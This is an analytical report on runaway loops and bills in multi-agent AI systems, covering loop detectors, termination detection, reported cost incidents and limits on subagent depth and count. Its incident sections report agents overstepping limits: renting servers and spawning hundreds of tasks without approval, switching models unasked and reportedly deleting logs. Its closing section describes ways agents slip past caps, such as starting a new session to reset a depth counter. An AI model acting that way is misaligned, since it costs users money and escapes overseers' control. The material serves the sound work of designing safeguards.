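These cases show that loops happen, but not how often. The best-known attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They developed it from 150 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces to test whether people could apply the labels consistently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model judge to label many more traces.

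Two of the 14 kinds of failure in MAST correspond closely to loops. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which uses MAST as a checklist, defines "step repetition" as needlessly repeating completed steps without new context, and "unaware of termination" as failing to recognise that the conditions for stopping have been met. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures in MAST, and unawareness of termination 12.4%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same two percentages for its own agents, probably because it reproduces the MAST chart, so they should not count as a second measurement.

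These are shares of failures, so they don't mean that 28% of runs end in a loop. They also come from 2025 frameworks and models, and later systems may differ.

The result may also depend on how the agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep private information. It found no counterpart to step repetition and argues that this failure requires a shared process. But Ash and Flux had separate memories and machines, and their exchange still lasted nine days. Separate contexts may prevent agents from losing track of a shared record, but two agents can still keep giving each other something to answer.

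### Looking for repetition

The simplest detector computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the tool name and inputs in each tool call. It keeps a list of recent hashes and stops the agent if the same one appears, for example, three times. This takes very little compute and works well for an agent that keeps sending the same request to a broken tool.

But even a tiny change to the input produces a different hash. Searches for "heat pump prices 2026" and "2026 heat pump prices" have different hashes, and a call that includes the current time never repeats. The detector can also stop useful work, such as a coding agent running the same tests after every edit. Including the tool's output in the hash helps, because the test results should change as the code improves. But if a polling agent's tool reports how long a job has been running, the output changes on every check, so the hash never repeats.

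A more sophisticated detector compares the meaning of messages as well as their exact text. tianpan.co summarises a study that compared detectors on 1,575 runs of a stock-market application. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cycles a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| What the detector examined | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Structure of the calls | 0.08 |
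| Similarity of meaning | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.72 |

The combined detector found 86% of the cycles. Together with its F1 score, this implies that about 38% of its alarms were false. These figures come from a single application, and a detector tuned for that application may do worse on others.

Loops whose wording changes each round are the hardest to catch. Claudius and Cash kept returning to the same few phrases, which a detector that compares the meaning of messages might catch. Ash and Flux moved from a question about coordination to the design of a protocol, so their later messages contained something new. Whether their exchange was wasteful depends on whether anybody wanted the protocol, which a detector can't determine by comparing messages.

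### Carrying the history with the request

A program can attach a list of earlier callers to each request instead of comparing content. In the customer service example, the conversation would return to the support agent with the list "support, billing". Because support is already on the list, the program could send the conversation to a person. The protocol that connects the internet's large networks uses the same idea to stop data from going in circles. Each network rejects any route whose list already includes that network.

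This check works regardless of how the messages are worded, but it depends on the agents' names. If a checker starts a new researcher for every revision, each researcher has a new name and the list contains no repeats. The program then has to compare roles instead, but a draft may need to go to a researcher and a checker several times. Limiting the number of visits is more flexible than forbidding a second one.

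Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses a counter of this kind in Lambda, which runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs. If the event is a new message in a queue and the code mistakenly writes its result to the same queue, the result triggers the code again. AWS introduced automatic detection of such loops in July 2023 (AWS, 2023). According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda keeps a count in data that travels with the event, increases it when the code sends the event on, and stops the next run after approximately 16 runs in one chain.

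The count works only if every service in the loop passes it on. For example, Lambda can't detect a loop that goes through Amazon's DynamoDB database, or one in which the customer's code uses an old version of the AWS software library. Agents create many such gaps because they may email each other, post in a chat channel or edit a shared document, and the count is then lost unless the receiving program can recover it. The program running each agent should also attach the count, because a model that has to copy it into each message may leave it out.

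Limiting the length of each chain can still allow a large number of runs. If every run triggers two more, a limit of 16 runs per chain allows 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 runs in total.

Some loops are intentional. A function might fetch a long list one page at a time, sending itself a message to get each next page. Lambda's default loop protection would stop it after about 16 pages. Customers can turn the protection off for such a function, although AWS advises against designing loops like this. An email about a stopped loop can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, but Lambda updates a usage metric immediately, and customers can set an alarm on it.

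### Agents that wait for each other

Agents can also get stuck without doing any work. Suppose the price researcher is waiting for the checker's verdict, and the checker is waiting for the researcher to supply a source. Neither can continue, which programmers call a deadlock. They can find a deadlock by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle and every agent in it needs the answer to continue, the agents will wait forever unless something interrupts them.

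This method finds agents that have stopped, so it misses agents that keep running without making progress. The support and billing agents never wait for each other, since each one ends its turn by handing the conversation over. The polling orchestrator is waiting, but the program would show it as active. A circle can also be harmless if one of its agents would accept an answer from outside it.

It is also difficult to know when a group of agents has finished. The lead agent may have all four reports while a helper is still running, using tokens and perhaps changing files. Checking each agent in turn is unreliable because an agent that was idle when checked may have since received a new message.

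Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980 for any computation that starts in one place and spreads through messages. Every message requires an acknowledgement, and the timing of the acknowledgements carries the information:

1. When a message wakes an idle agent, the agent remembers the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement.
2. While it is active, it acknowledges any further messages immediately.
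3. When it has finished its own work and received acknowledgements for everything it sent, it acknowledges its parent's message and becomes idle again.
4. When the first agent has finished its work and received all of its acknowledgements, the whole computation has ended.

In the heat-pump example, a helper acknowledges the price researcher's message after finishing its work. Only then can the price researcher acknowledge the lead agent's message. The lead agent therefore can't receive its last acknowledgement while any helper is still working, however many levels down. This requires one extra message for every message sent.

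The method detects when the work has ended but cannot make it end. If the price researcher and the checker kept replying to each other forever, the lead agent would never receive its last acknowledgement. The missing acknowledgement would correctly indicate that the work had not finished, but not whether it ever would. The lead agent would also wait forever if an agent crashed before sending its acknowledgement, unless the program could detect the crash some other way.

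The method also assumes that an idle agent starts again only when it receives a message. Flux's scheduled job broke that assumption, because a clock would wake Flux without a message. A count of messages between agents would not have included Ash's background scripts, so Ash could have acknowledged its task while both scripts were still running. The method would be reliable for agents only if a program treated every background process and scheduled job as another participant that must report when it has finished.

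### Stopping an agent that is making progress

Repetition alone is a poor reason to stop an agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* used MAST to label runs by investigation agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Stopping every run that repeated a step would have interrupted a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Some of the repetition was probably normal exploration, such as returning to earlier evidence after learning something new.

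Measuring progress is more informative where the task allows it. A program can count the software tests that pass after each edit. For the heat-pump draft, the company could give the checker a fixed list of requirements before work begins, such as a date and a currency for every price. It could then count how many remain unmet after each revision, so that new objections outside the list wouldn't keep the loop going. If the count hasn't fallen for three rounds, the program can pause the agents and show a person the latest draft.

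Three rounds is still an arbitrary number, and the fourth attempt might have succeeded. Stopping too early does much less harm if the agents are paused with their work preserved than if they are shut down, because a person can tell them to continue. Nobody is there to do that when the system runs unattended overnight, which is also when a runaway loop is likely to last longest.

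## Runaway bills on record and how well they are documented

A runaway bill is one that the person paying did not intend and would have stopped if they had noticed in time. A large bill for AI agents is not necessarily a runaway bill. In one month, the project behind OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's models, with 100 Codex agents running at once. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, treats this as the price of using agents heavily, not as an accident.

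Reports of runaway bills mix estimates, invoices and amounts paid. An estimate is a token count multiplied by assumed prices. An invoice shows what the provider charged, but the customer may pay less if the provider agrees to a reduction.

### The accounting agent

The best-documented large loss comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google that investigates incidents for its clients. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on its own field observations and those of Google's threat intelligence group. One of its cases concerns a global financial-services provider that used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarises what happened:

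1. The agent came across a corrupted null value. Null is the marker for an empty field.
2. The tool that the agent called to format the record failed.
3. The agent tried again and again to correct the record, making more paid calls with each attempt.
4. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000.

The agent also disrupted live business transactions, because it could write to the company's billing databases as well as read them. No attacker was involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same total.

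These figures imply more than four calls per second at an average of about $3.30 each. A single agent that waits for each reply before making the next call would normally be much slower, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel. The average price is also high for a model call, since $3.30 buys about 660,000 input tokens at $5 per million. Either the prompts were extremely long or some of the calls went to other paid services.

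Churchill does not explain how the company noticed. The agent had no spending ceiling, no cap on its rate of calls and no rule to stop when a tool failed. An alert would have limited the loss only if somebody had acted on it very quickly, because at more than $800 a minute, a ten-minute delay would have added about $8,000.

Mandiant's report is the strongest source here for a loss of this size, because Mandiant works directly on its clients' incidents and the report's argument, which is mostly about attackers, does not depend on this case. However, Mandiant does not name the client, so outsiders cannot check the story with the company. Google also sells security products, some of which the report recommends.

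### A wallet that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, lost a much smaller sum and described the loss under his own name in an interview with *Fortune* (Lichtenberg 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). He had been writing code with Claude over a weekend, partly from his phone, and paying from a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. At dinner he checked his usage dashboard and found that the weekend had cost him $1,000.

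Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had exempted himself. The wallet also refilled automatically, so the work did not stop when the balance ran out. A user on OpenAI's forum describes a similar arrangement in *Codex using credits and charging undue payments*. When the account ran out of credits, OpenAI charged the user's card until they turned off automatic billing.

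Jenkins blamed some of the cost on the agent's mistakes, but he also described approving one suggestion after another until the project had drifted somewhere he didn't want. This was not a clear case of an agent running away by itself, because a person was taking part in the conversation and didn't see the price. The evidence for the sum is good, since Jenkins had little reason to invent an embarrassing but minor expense.

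### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques that connect the internet's large networks. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan it ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) identifies the operator as lantian, a pseudonymous blogger.

The agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure. It rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that Cross says a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The five servers account for only a small part of the bill. To reach $6,531 in 24 hours, each would have had to cost about $54 an hour, but servers of that size rent for a few dollars an hour.

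According to Cross, most of the cost came from retries. The agent used a template, a file that lists the equipment AWS should set up. When the deployment hit errors, the agent resubmitted the same template, and each attempt created another set of servers and load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. The earlier sets kept running, so each retry added a new hourly charge, whereas retrying a request that only reads data usually costs little.

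The operator noticed the charges after about a day and shut the agent down, then asked the DN42 community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29% of the original. The agent did not have to estimate the cost or get approval before renting servers, and there was no limit on the number of deployments. A cap on tokens might not have helped, because a short model call can rent a server that runs for days.

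Members of the DN42 community had noticed the heavy traffic and tried to distract the agent with misleading text, but it kept going. They had no means of shutting it down, and the operator did so without any reported difficulty, so Cross overstates the case by describing the agent's behavior as resistance to shutdown.

This case is weaker than Jenkins's because the operator is pseudonymous and the report is second-hand. But the agent left public traces, including pull requests (proposed changes) in the DN42 registry, which other members could see at the time. These traces support part of the story independently of the operator, who is the only source for the bill.

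### 826 child tasks from one prompt

The largest reported bill is also one of the hardest to check. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex user who, on July 10, 2026, asked for a check of one product module's user interface. Codex created 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol without asking the user to confirm either step. The work spread from the interface to login systems, security, audits and release preparation.

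The user had set no spending cap or alert, and Codex apparently had no effective limit on the number of tasks. Cross does not explain how the user discovered the problem, which became public on September 26. By then most of the detailed logs were gone. About 2,550 older threads remained on the user's computer, but they contained only metadata, with no record of what the agents had done. Cross writes that the agent deleted the logs, but this is hard to confirm without the logs themselves.

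The $78,000 is an estimate, although Cross's headline omits that word. The most specific evidence is a group of 104 child tasks that accounted for about 147.9 billion "local token counters", or about 1.4 billion tokens per task. The cost depends almost entirely on how many of those tokens came from the cache.

GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*. Cached input should cost $0.50 per million, because Amplifying lists it at a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.5, and Schmalbach, a software developer, notes that OpenAI charges the same token prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long Codex run that baarse reports in *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor* gives a realistic mixture of cached and uncached input, with 98.7% of the input coming from the cache.

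| Assumption about the 147.9 billion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| All cached input | $73,950 |
| 98.7% cached input, as in baarse's run | about $82,600 |
| OpenClaw's average cost per token | about $320,000 |
| All new input | $739,500 |

The first two rows come close to $78,000 even without the cost of output and of writing to the cache. This suggests that the user, or someone helping the user, calculated the figure by applying list prices to the counters rather than taking it from a bill. But the counters cover only 104 of the 826 tasks. If they are accurate and the other 722 tasks used a comparable amount, the total at list prices should be far higher than $78,000.

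The counters may not be accurate. *Harness or Model?* corrected accounts that counted some cached tokens twice, and adding up the counters of many related tasks can cause more double counting. Users can also misread correct counters. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user retracted a description of 9.31 billion tokens as "billed tokens" after finding that 97.9% were cached text the program had resent.

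Cross cites no invoice. If the user had a subscription, the tokens might have used up an allowance without any further charge. Cross discusses OpenAI's response only to other incidents, including abnormal use of Codex credits in June. There appears to be no public report by the user and no reply from OpenAI about the 826 tasks, so the case rests on one secondary article. That article is also unclear about the software involved, describing both GPT-5.5 and the Codex program as the early test version.

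Codex can certainly start a great many agents. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a public bug report of 632 session loops running at once and 248 sessions created over two days, which used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, November 2026) reports a similar case, in which a single prompt led to 23 hours of work and 22 long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of those tokens. Both cases make the 826 tasks more believable, but neither confirms the $78,000.

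### The $47,000 loop

Writers on AI agents often repeat a story about two agents that talked to each other for eleven days and cost their owners $47,000. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces it to an article by the engineer Teja Kusireddy, *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a company developing a multi-agent platform. The figures match, so both almost certainly refer to the same original account.

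In ZenML's summary, a team used four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange. The team had no limit on the number of rounds, no alerts about cost and no tool for viewing the conversation. A summary republished by Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* keeps the original "we" and gives the same total, with the same costs for the first and last weeks. ZenML lists all four weeks:

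| Week | Published cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | $127 | $127 |
| Second | $891 | $1,018 |
| Third | $6,240 | $7,258 |
| Fourth | $18,400 | $25,658 |

The weekly costs add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 (45%) of the reported $47,000 unexplained. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the gap to infrastructure and computing costs that the original did not itemise. That is possible, but the infrastructure the team built afterwards cost only about $800 a month before any agents ran. Another eight days of the loop at the week 4 rate would also account for the gap, but ZenML says the team stopped it in week 4.

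The two durations are consistent if the team ran the system for four weeks and the loop ran for the last eleven days. The loop would then have started in the middle of week 3, too late to explain why costs rose sevenfold between the first week and the second. A single loop also does not easily explain costs that keep multiplying. An exchange with a loop gain of 1 runs at a steady rate, and each call gets more expensive only until the context window is full. New user requests that kept starting new loops might explain the growth, but ZenML's summary mentions only one loop.

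Later writers added details. Okodi assigned the agents research, analysis, verification and summary roles and described the verification agent repeatedly rejecting the analysis, but states that the roles are illustrative and that the original does not name the agents. RapidFlow Automation gives the same roles and the same argument over revisions but presents them as fact. The retellings also differ on how the team found out. In Okodi's version somebody opened an invoice, while in RapidFlow Automation's the team checked a dashboard.

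The same sum then appeared in a different story. byteiota's *Claude Code v2.1.172* reports that a financial services team used 23 subagents for a "simple" code quality project and received a $47,000 invoice three days later. byteiota names neither the team nor a source. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse*, which calls itself a technical postmortem, had already linked $47,000 to Claude subagents in April 2026. It attributes the cost to subagents starting their own subagents, but byteiota says Claude Code did not allow this until June 10. It is more likely that the number from the first story became attached to a new one than that two unrelated teams lost the same round sum.

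The original story still has some value because an engineer gave a first-hand account under their own name, and other cases show that agents do get into such loops. The rate of spending is also possible. A loss of $47,000 in eleven days is $178 an hour, or about 36 million tokens at $5 per million, and the polling orchestrator at Relux Works used at least twice as many tokens per hour. We can reasonably say that a team reported a loop between two agents and published weekly costs of $25,658. The $47,000 total, the start of the loop and the content of the messages remain uncertain.

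### Which losses become public

These cases are not a representative sample, partly because most people have little reason to publicise a small loss. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that a feature had used part of an allowance overnight. Few people outside the forum are likely to have read the post. A Semafor journalist wrote about losing just under $500 to a Codex agent that kept reviewing the same data on a computer the journalist was not checking. Most people who lose $500 this way do not write for a news outlet and are not interviewed by *Fortune*, as Jenkins was.

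Companies with large losses may also prefer to keep quiet. The financial-services provider in Mandiant's report remains anonymous, and the case might never have become public if the company had handled it internally. Customers who get a quick refund also have less reason to complain. The losses that become public therefore tend to be large, unusual or useful to the person describing them.

Stories of runaway bills are often useful for selling something. GetOnStack offered its own platform as the remedy for the problems in Kusireddy's account, and ZenML warned its readers about the promotional content. Okodi is building a tool for monitoring agents, and RapidFlow Automation promotes its own agent business. Septim Labs described a kind of cost tool that was not yet on the market. Stories told for commercial reasons can still be true, and people who have lost money to a fault are quite likely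 to build something to prevent it. But sellers have a reason to repeat the highest figure and little reason to check whether the weekly costs add up. Journalists have a similar incentive. The DN42 headline, for example, gave the original $6,531 rather than the $1,894 left after AWS reduced the bill.

The number of retellings is therefore no guide to how often such losses happen. A catalogue by Vaughan (2026) sorts 63 cases of overspending into eight groups, including endless retries, agents that continue after finishing their task, and subagents that each spend their parent's full budget. The catalogue is better evidence than the few famous cases, but it covers only reported overruns and does not count the runs that went normally.

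Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking companies that have not come forward. Lichtenberg cites one by WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. But an overrun can come from popular tools or poor planning as well as from a runaway agent, and WitnessAI sells software for controlling how companies use AI.

These cases also provide little evidence of how well limits work. None of the agents had an effective cap, partly because nobody writes an article about a loop that a cap stopped at $50. Measuring the effect of caps would require a provider to publish how often agents reach them and what those agents were doing at the time.

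The strongest evidence for large runaway bills comes from cases with single agents. The evidence for all three multi-agent cases has serious gaps, although Relux Works and rulestack give first-hand evidence that teams of agents can use billions of tokens. In the table, the evidence grade rates the source of each story, and the last column gives the main reason for doubt.

| Case | Reported sum | One agent or several | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
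|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | One | Investigator report | Mandiant does not name the client |
| Refilling wallet | $1,000 | One | Named first-hand account | Jenkins was partly directing the work |
| DN42 scan | $6,531, reduced to $1,894 | One | Anonymous, with public traces | The operator uses a pseudonym |
| Loop between two agents | $47,000 | Several | Named first-hand account | Weekly costs add up to only $25,658 |
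| 826 Codex tasks | $78,000 | Several | Anonymous | The sum is an estimate, with no known invoice |
| 23 subagents | $47,000 | Several | Untraceable | byteiota gives no source, and the sum matches an older story |

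## Limits on depth, width and number of agents

The simplest way to cap a system of agents is to limit how many there are. The program that runs the agents can enforce this limit without understanding the task, and the limit works even if every agent is behaving sensibly. But there are several ways to count agents, and limiting one count can leave the others unlimited.

### How a depth limit works

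To limit depth, the program attaches a counter to every call. In the heat-pump example it would work like this:

1. The lead agent has a depth of 0.
2. When the lead agent starts the price researcher, the program records the researcher's depth as 1. The researcher's helpers get a depth of 2, and so on.
3. Before it runs a new agent, the program compares that agent's depth with the limit.
4. If the agent is at the limit, the program leaves the tool for starting agents out of the list it sends to the model.

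A depth limit that removes the tool for starting agents is more reliable than a written instruction to start fewer, because a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, even if its task message tells it to delegate. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the current setting always applies, so lowering the limit also takes the tool away from existing agents.

Claude Code makes an exception for forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of the caller's conversation. A fork at the limit keeps the tool for calling other agents, but the tool returns an error. Anthropic says forks are relatively cheap because their instructions and tool definitions match the caller's and can come from the cache. Removing the tool would break that match, which probably explains the exception.

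A depth limit works well against trees that grow slowly for a long time, but much less well against wide trees. With a limit of five levels below the first agent, the average tree has about 5.9 agents if each agent starts 0.99 others on average, and about 6.3 if each starts 1.02, so crossing the threshold of 1 makes little difference. If every agent starts five others, the tree has 3,906 agents under the same limit.

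### Four different caps

People often confuse four caps, each of which leaves something without a limit:

| Cap | Example | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 level | The lead agent can start 1,000 researchers directly |
| Active children per agent | 5 | Each child can start five more, at every level |
| Agents running at once | 20 | New agents can replace finished ones indefinitely |
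| Agents started in total | 200 | Each agent can keep working indefinitely |

A session that runs 20 agents at a time, each for ten minutes, can start 2,880 in a day. A total cap of 200 would stop the session from starting more after 100 minutes, but it would not limit the work of those already running. It would not have affected the 22 long-lived subagents in rulestack's case, which used about 106 million tokens each, or Mandiant's accounting agent, which made its 15,000 calls without any subagents.

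Limits on depth and on active children together restrict how many agents can be active at once, but not the total number started. An orchestrator can wait for its five subagents to finish and then start five more. The tree formula gives a limit on the total only if the program counts every child an agent has ever started.

### Default settings

Three coding and assistant programs had quite different defaults in 2026:

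| Program | Depth | Active children per agent | Running at once | Started in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June | 1 | None listed | 6 | None listed |
| OpenClaw, October | 5 | 5 | 8 for each calling agent | None listed |
| Claude Code, November | 3 | None listed | 20 | No cap |

OpenClaw's defaults permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active subagents, because every agent above the bottom level can have five of its own. The cap of eight running at once doesn't lower this figure, since it also applies to each calling agent separately and is higher than five. OpenClaw accurately describes the cap on children as a protection against runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator, but the cap protects much less against a whole tree of orchestrators. Users can raise it to 20, which would permit about 3.4 million active subagents. A computer would run out of memory long before that, so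 these totals show how loose the settings are, not how many subagents users should expect to see. With the default cap of five, lowering the depth from five to two reduces the maximum from 3,905 to 30.

Codex had a default depth limit of 1, so the main agent could start subagents but those subagents could not start others. OpenAI advised users to keep this setting unless they specifically needed deeper delegation, because with a higher limit a broad instruction to delegate could lead to "repeated fan-out". It also warned that the default cap of six open threads, or six agents at once, would not remove the cost risk of deeper delegation. If these defaults applied to the user whose prompt led to 826 child tasks in July, the thread cap would not have prevented those tasks, because they could have run six at a time.

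A Claude Code session can exceed the cap of 20 in several ways. Anthropic does not enforce the cap in the optional Ultracode mode. Forks that the user starts count toward the cap but can exceed it, as can finished subagents that Claude resumes. Agent teams have their own limits, as do workflows, which are scripts that start agents. In September, Anthropic added a setting that lets users raise a workflow's limit to as many as 256 agents at once.

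### How Claude Code's limits changed during 2026

Claude Code version 2.1.172, which Anthropic released in the week of June 8–12, first let subagents start their own subagents. It capped chains of subagents at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

Six weeks later the defaults became much stricter. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) reports that, with a release on July 19, Claude was instructed not to start subagents unless the user asked for them. A request for thorough work, or a task with several parts, was no longer a sufficient reason. Version 2.1.217, released on July 21, turned nesting off by default and introduced the cap of 20 running subagents. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) explains that the cap was meant to prevent a single message from starting background agents without limit. It gives no reason for the change to nesting.

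Anthropic then removed a different limit, Claude Code's cap of 200 subagents per session, in a release on August 7. The cap had prevented long-running sessions from starting new subagents, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The limits on depth and on the number of agents running at once remained.

By late November the default depth was three levels. Anthropic's changelog for late July to November 10 doesn't list this change, so it's unclear when or why the default changed.

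A total cap restricts long sessions even if they start agents slowly. An alternative to removing it is a limit that resets. Claude Code also used to stop searching the web after 200 searches in an interactive session, but in October Anthropic replaced this cap with an allowance that refills at 100 searches an hour. In the desktop app, a session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions, then has to wait until the user types something. Applied to subagents, either method would let a long session keep starting them, and the second would also stop it from starting them all night while the user was away.

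### A precedent from internet telephony

Engineers who design internet phone systems dealt with a similar problem in the 2000s. In the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls, servers called proxies pass a call request towards the recipient. A proxy can fork the request by sending copies to several addresses, such as a desk phone and a mobile. Each request carries a counter, with a recommended starting value of 70, and every proxy that forwards the request lowers the counter by one. The counter limits depth because forwarding stops when it reaches zero.

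*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008; RFC 5393) showed how little protection a hop limit gave. It describes two servers with two addresses each. Every address forwards its requests to both addresses on the other server, so one request becomes two, then four, then eight. By the time the hop counters reach zero, the servers have handled 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, more than two sextillion. At least 2⁷⁰ of them are active at the same time near the end.

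Engineers tried a version of this at a test event, using servers that limited the counter to 20. After a handful of messages, the servers began to flood each other. A few restarted during the test and then rejoined the flood. The engineers stopped the test after several hours, but Sparks and colleagues estimated that the single call request would have taken just under ten days to finish. With a counter of 70, it would have taken trillions of years.

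The first remedy was a loop check. Before a proxy forks a request, it must check that the same request has not already passed through it on the way to the same destination. This reduces the two-server example to 14 messages. The check is much less effective if an attacker controls more addresses, because a request can visit them in many different orders before it repeats one. With ten addresses that each forward to all ten, the servers still handle 9,864,100 requests.

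Sparks and colleagues therefore added a limit on breadth. A request starts with an allowance of 60 branches, and a proxy that forks it must divide the allowance among the copies. For example, a request with an allowance of 4 could go to two proxies with 2 each, and from there to four proxies with 1 each. A proxy that receives an allowance of 1 can still try several addresses, but only one at a time. When a branch finishes, the proxy can reuse that branch's share.

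Because of this reuse, the allowance limits how many branches are active at once but not the total. Sparks and colleagues acknowledge that it spreads an attack's traffic over a longer period without reducing it, which gives operators more time to notice and respond. They also considered a version in which finished branches did not return their shares. This would have capped the total number of branches per call request, but they rejected it because they thought it would break existing phone networks. They rejected a lower starting value for the counter because some requests might no longer have reached their destinations.

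Spreading work out over time is less useful for agents than for phone networks. A phone network mainly needs to avoid overload, whereas a person who runs agents pays for every token. A thousand subagents cost about the same whether they run all at once or 20 at a time. The slower run only saves money if somebody notices it and stops it before it finishes.

### Sharing an allowance across a tree

SIP's method of dividing an allowance could still be useful for agents, because the alternatives have drawbacks. Claude Code, for example, uses one pool of 20 slots for the whole session. If an agent waiting for its subagents still counts as running, the four researchers and their 16 helpers in the 85-agent heat-pump tree would fill the pool, and the helpers could not start any of the 64 agents meant to check individual sources.

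Claude Code refuses such requests, so the helpers can check the sources themselves. A program that queued the requests instead would deadlock, because every helper would be waiting for a free slot and none would open until one of them finished.

OpenClaw avoids this by giving each calling agent its own slots, which is also why its limits allow up to 3,905 agents. Dividing one allowance among the agents avoids both problems. Suppose the lead agent has 60 shares and gives 15 to each researcher. Every active agent needs at least one share, so each level can hold at most 60 agents and five levels can hold at most 300. An agent with a single share can still start subagents one at a time, so no agent gets stuck waiting for a slot.

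The disadvantage is that the calling agent has to set the shares before it knows how much work each part involves. If the regulation researcher needs 30 helpers and the price researcher needs none, an equal division slows down the report.

### Useful work that a limit can block

The main objection to low limits is that they make it harder to divide a task sensibly. Anthropic gives the example of a code reviewer that starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. This requires two levels below the main conversation, so Claude Code's July default blocked it unless the user changed the setting.

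A depth limit of one can usually be worked around. The reviewer can return its list of problems, and the lead agent can start the verifiers itself. The number of agents stays the same, but the verifiers' reports now go into the lead agent's context instead of the reviewer's. If 40 verifiers each return 1,000 tokens, the lead agent rereads 40,000 more tokens at every later step.

A total cap is harder to work around, but it can also block work the user wants. Codex has an experimental tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, for example to review every file in a project. A spreadsheet with 500 rows leads to 500 subagents, all of which the user wanted. A cap of 200 would have stopped the 826 unwanted tasks in July, but it would also stop this job.

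There is little evidence that deep trees are worth their cost. The large improvement on financial analysis in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, for example, came from a lead agent with a single level of subagents. Defaults of one to three levels therefore probably block few arrangements with a measured benefit, although newer models may make better use of deeper trees. Users can also raise a limit that is too low after seeing what it blocked, but they may discover that a limit is too high only when they are billed.

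### What agents do when they reach a limit

An agent that can't start a subagent may do the work itself, try again, report that it could not finish, or look for another way to get the same result.

SIP proxies can report the problem to the caller with code 440, which means that the request did not reach every possible destination. Agents' reports can be less clear. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent runs out of turns, but Anthropic describes no such mark for one that reaches the depth limit. That subagent does its work alone and returns an ordinary summary. If a reviewer was supposed to start independent verifiers but checked its own findings instead, the lead agent might get no sign of this.

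According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), the July release included instructions for Claude to complete the work directly when it reaches a limit, or ask the user to raise the setting, instead of retrying. The error message for the cap of 20 also includes an instruction not to retry. However, a slot opens as soon as any subagent finishes, so an agent could reasonably wait for one report before starting the next subagent. Asking the user works well during the day, but at night the agent may wait until morning for an answer.

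If Claude's safeguards stop a subagent, the main agent should not simply do the same task itself. In November, Anthropic changed its instructions for this situation so that Claude now retries with a narrower request or tells the user.

Agents may also get around a limit without meaning to evade it. When Claude has used up its web searches, it receives a notice, to which Anthropic in October added an instruction not to open a search engine in a browser instead. Depth limits have a similar weakness, because subagents in Claude Code can usually run shell commands, including one that starts a new Claude Code session. Unless the program passes on the depth counter, the new session begins at depth 0 and can start another full tree of subagents. Sparks and colleagues warned of the same problem in telephony, where a call that leaves the SIP network and comes back may lose its counters.

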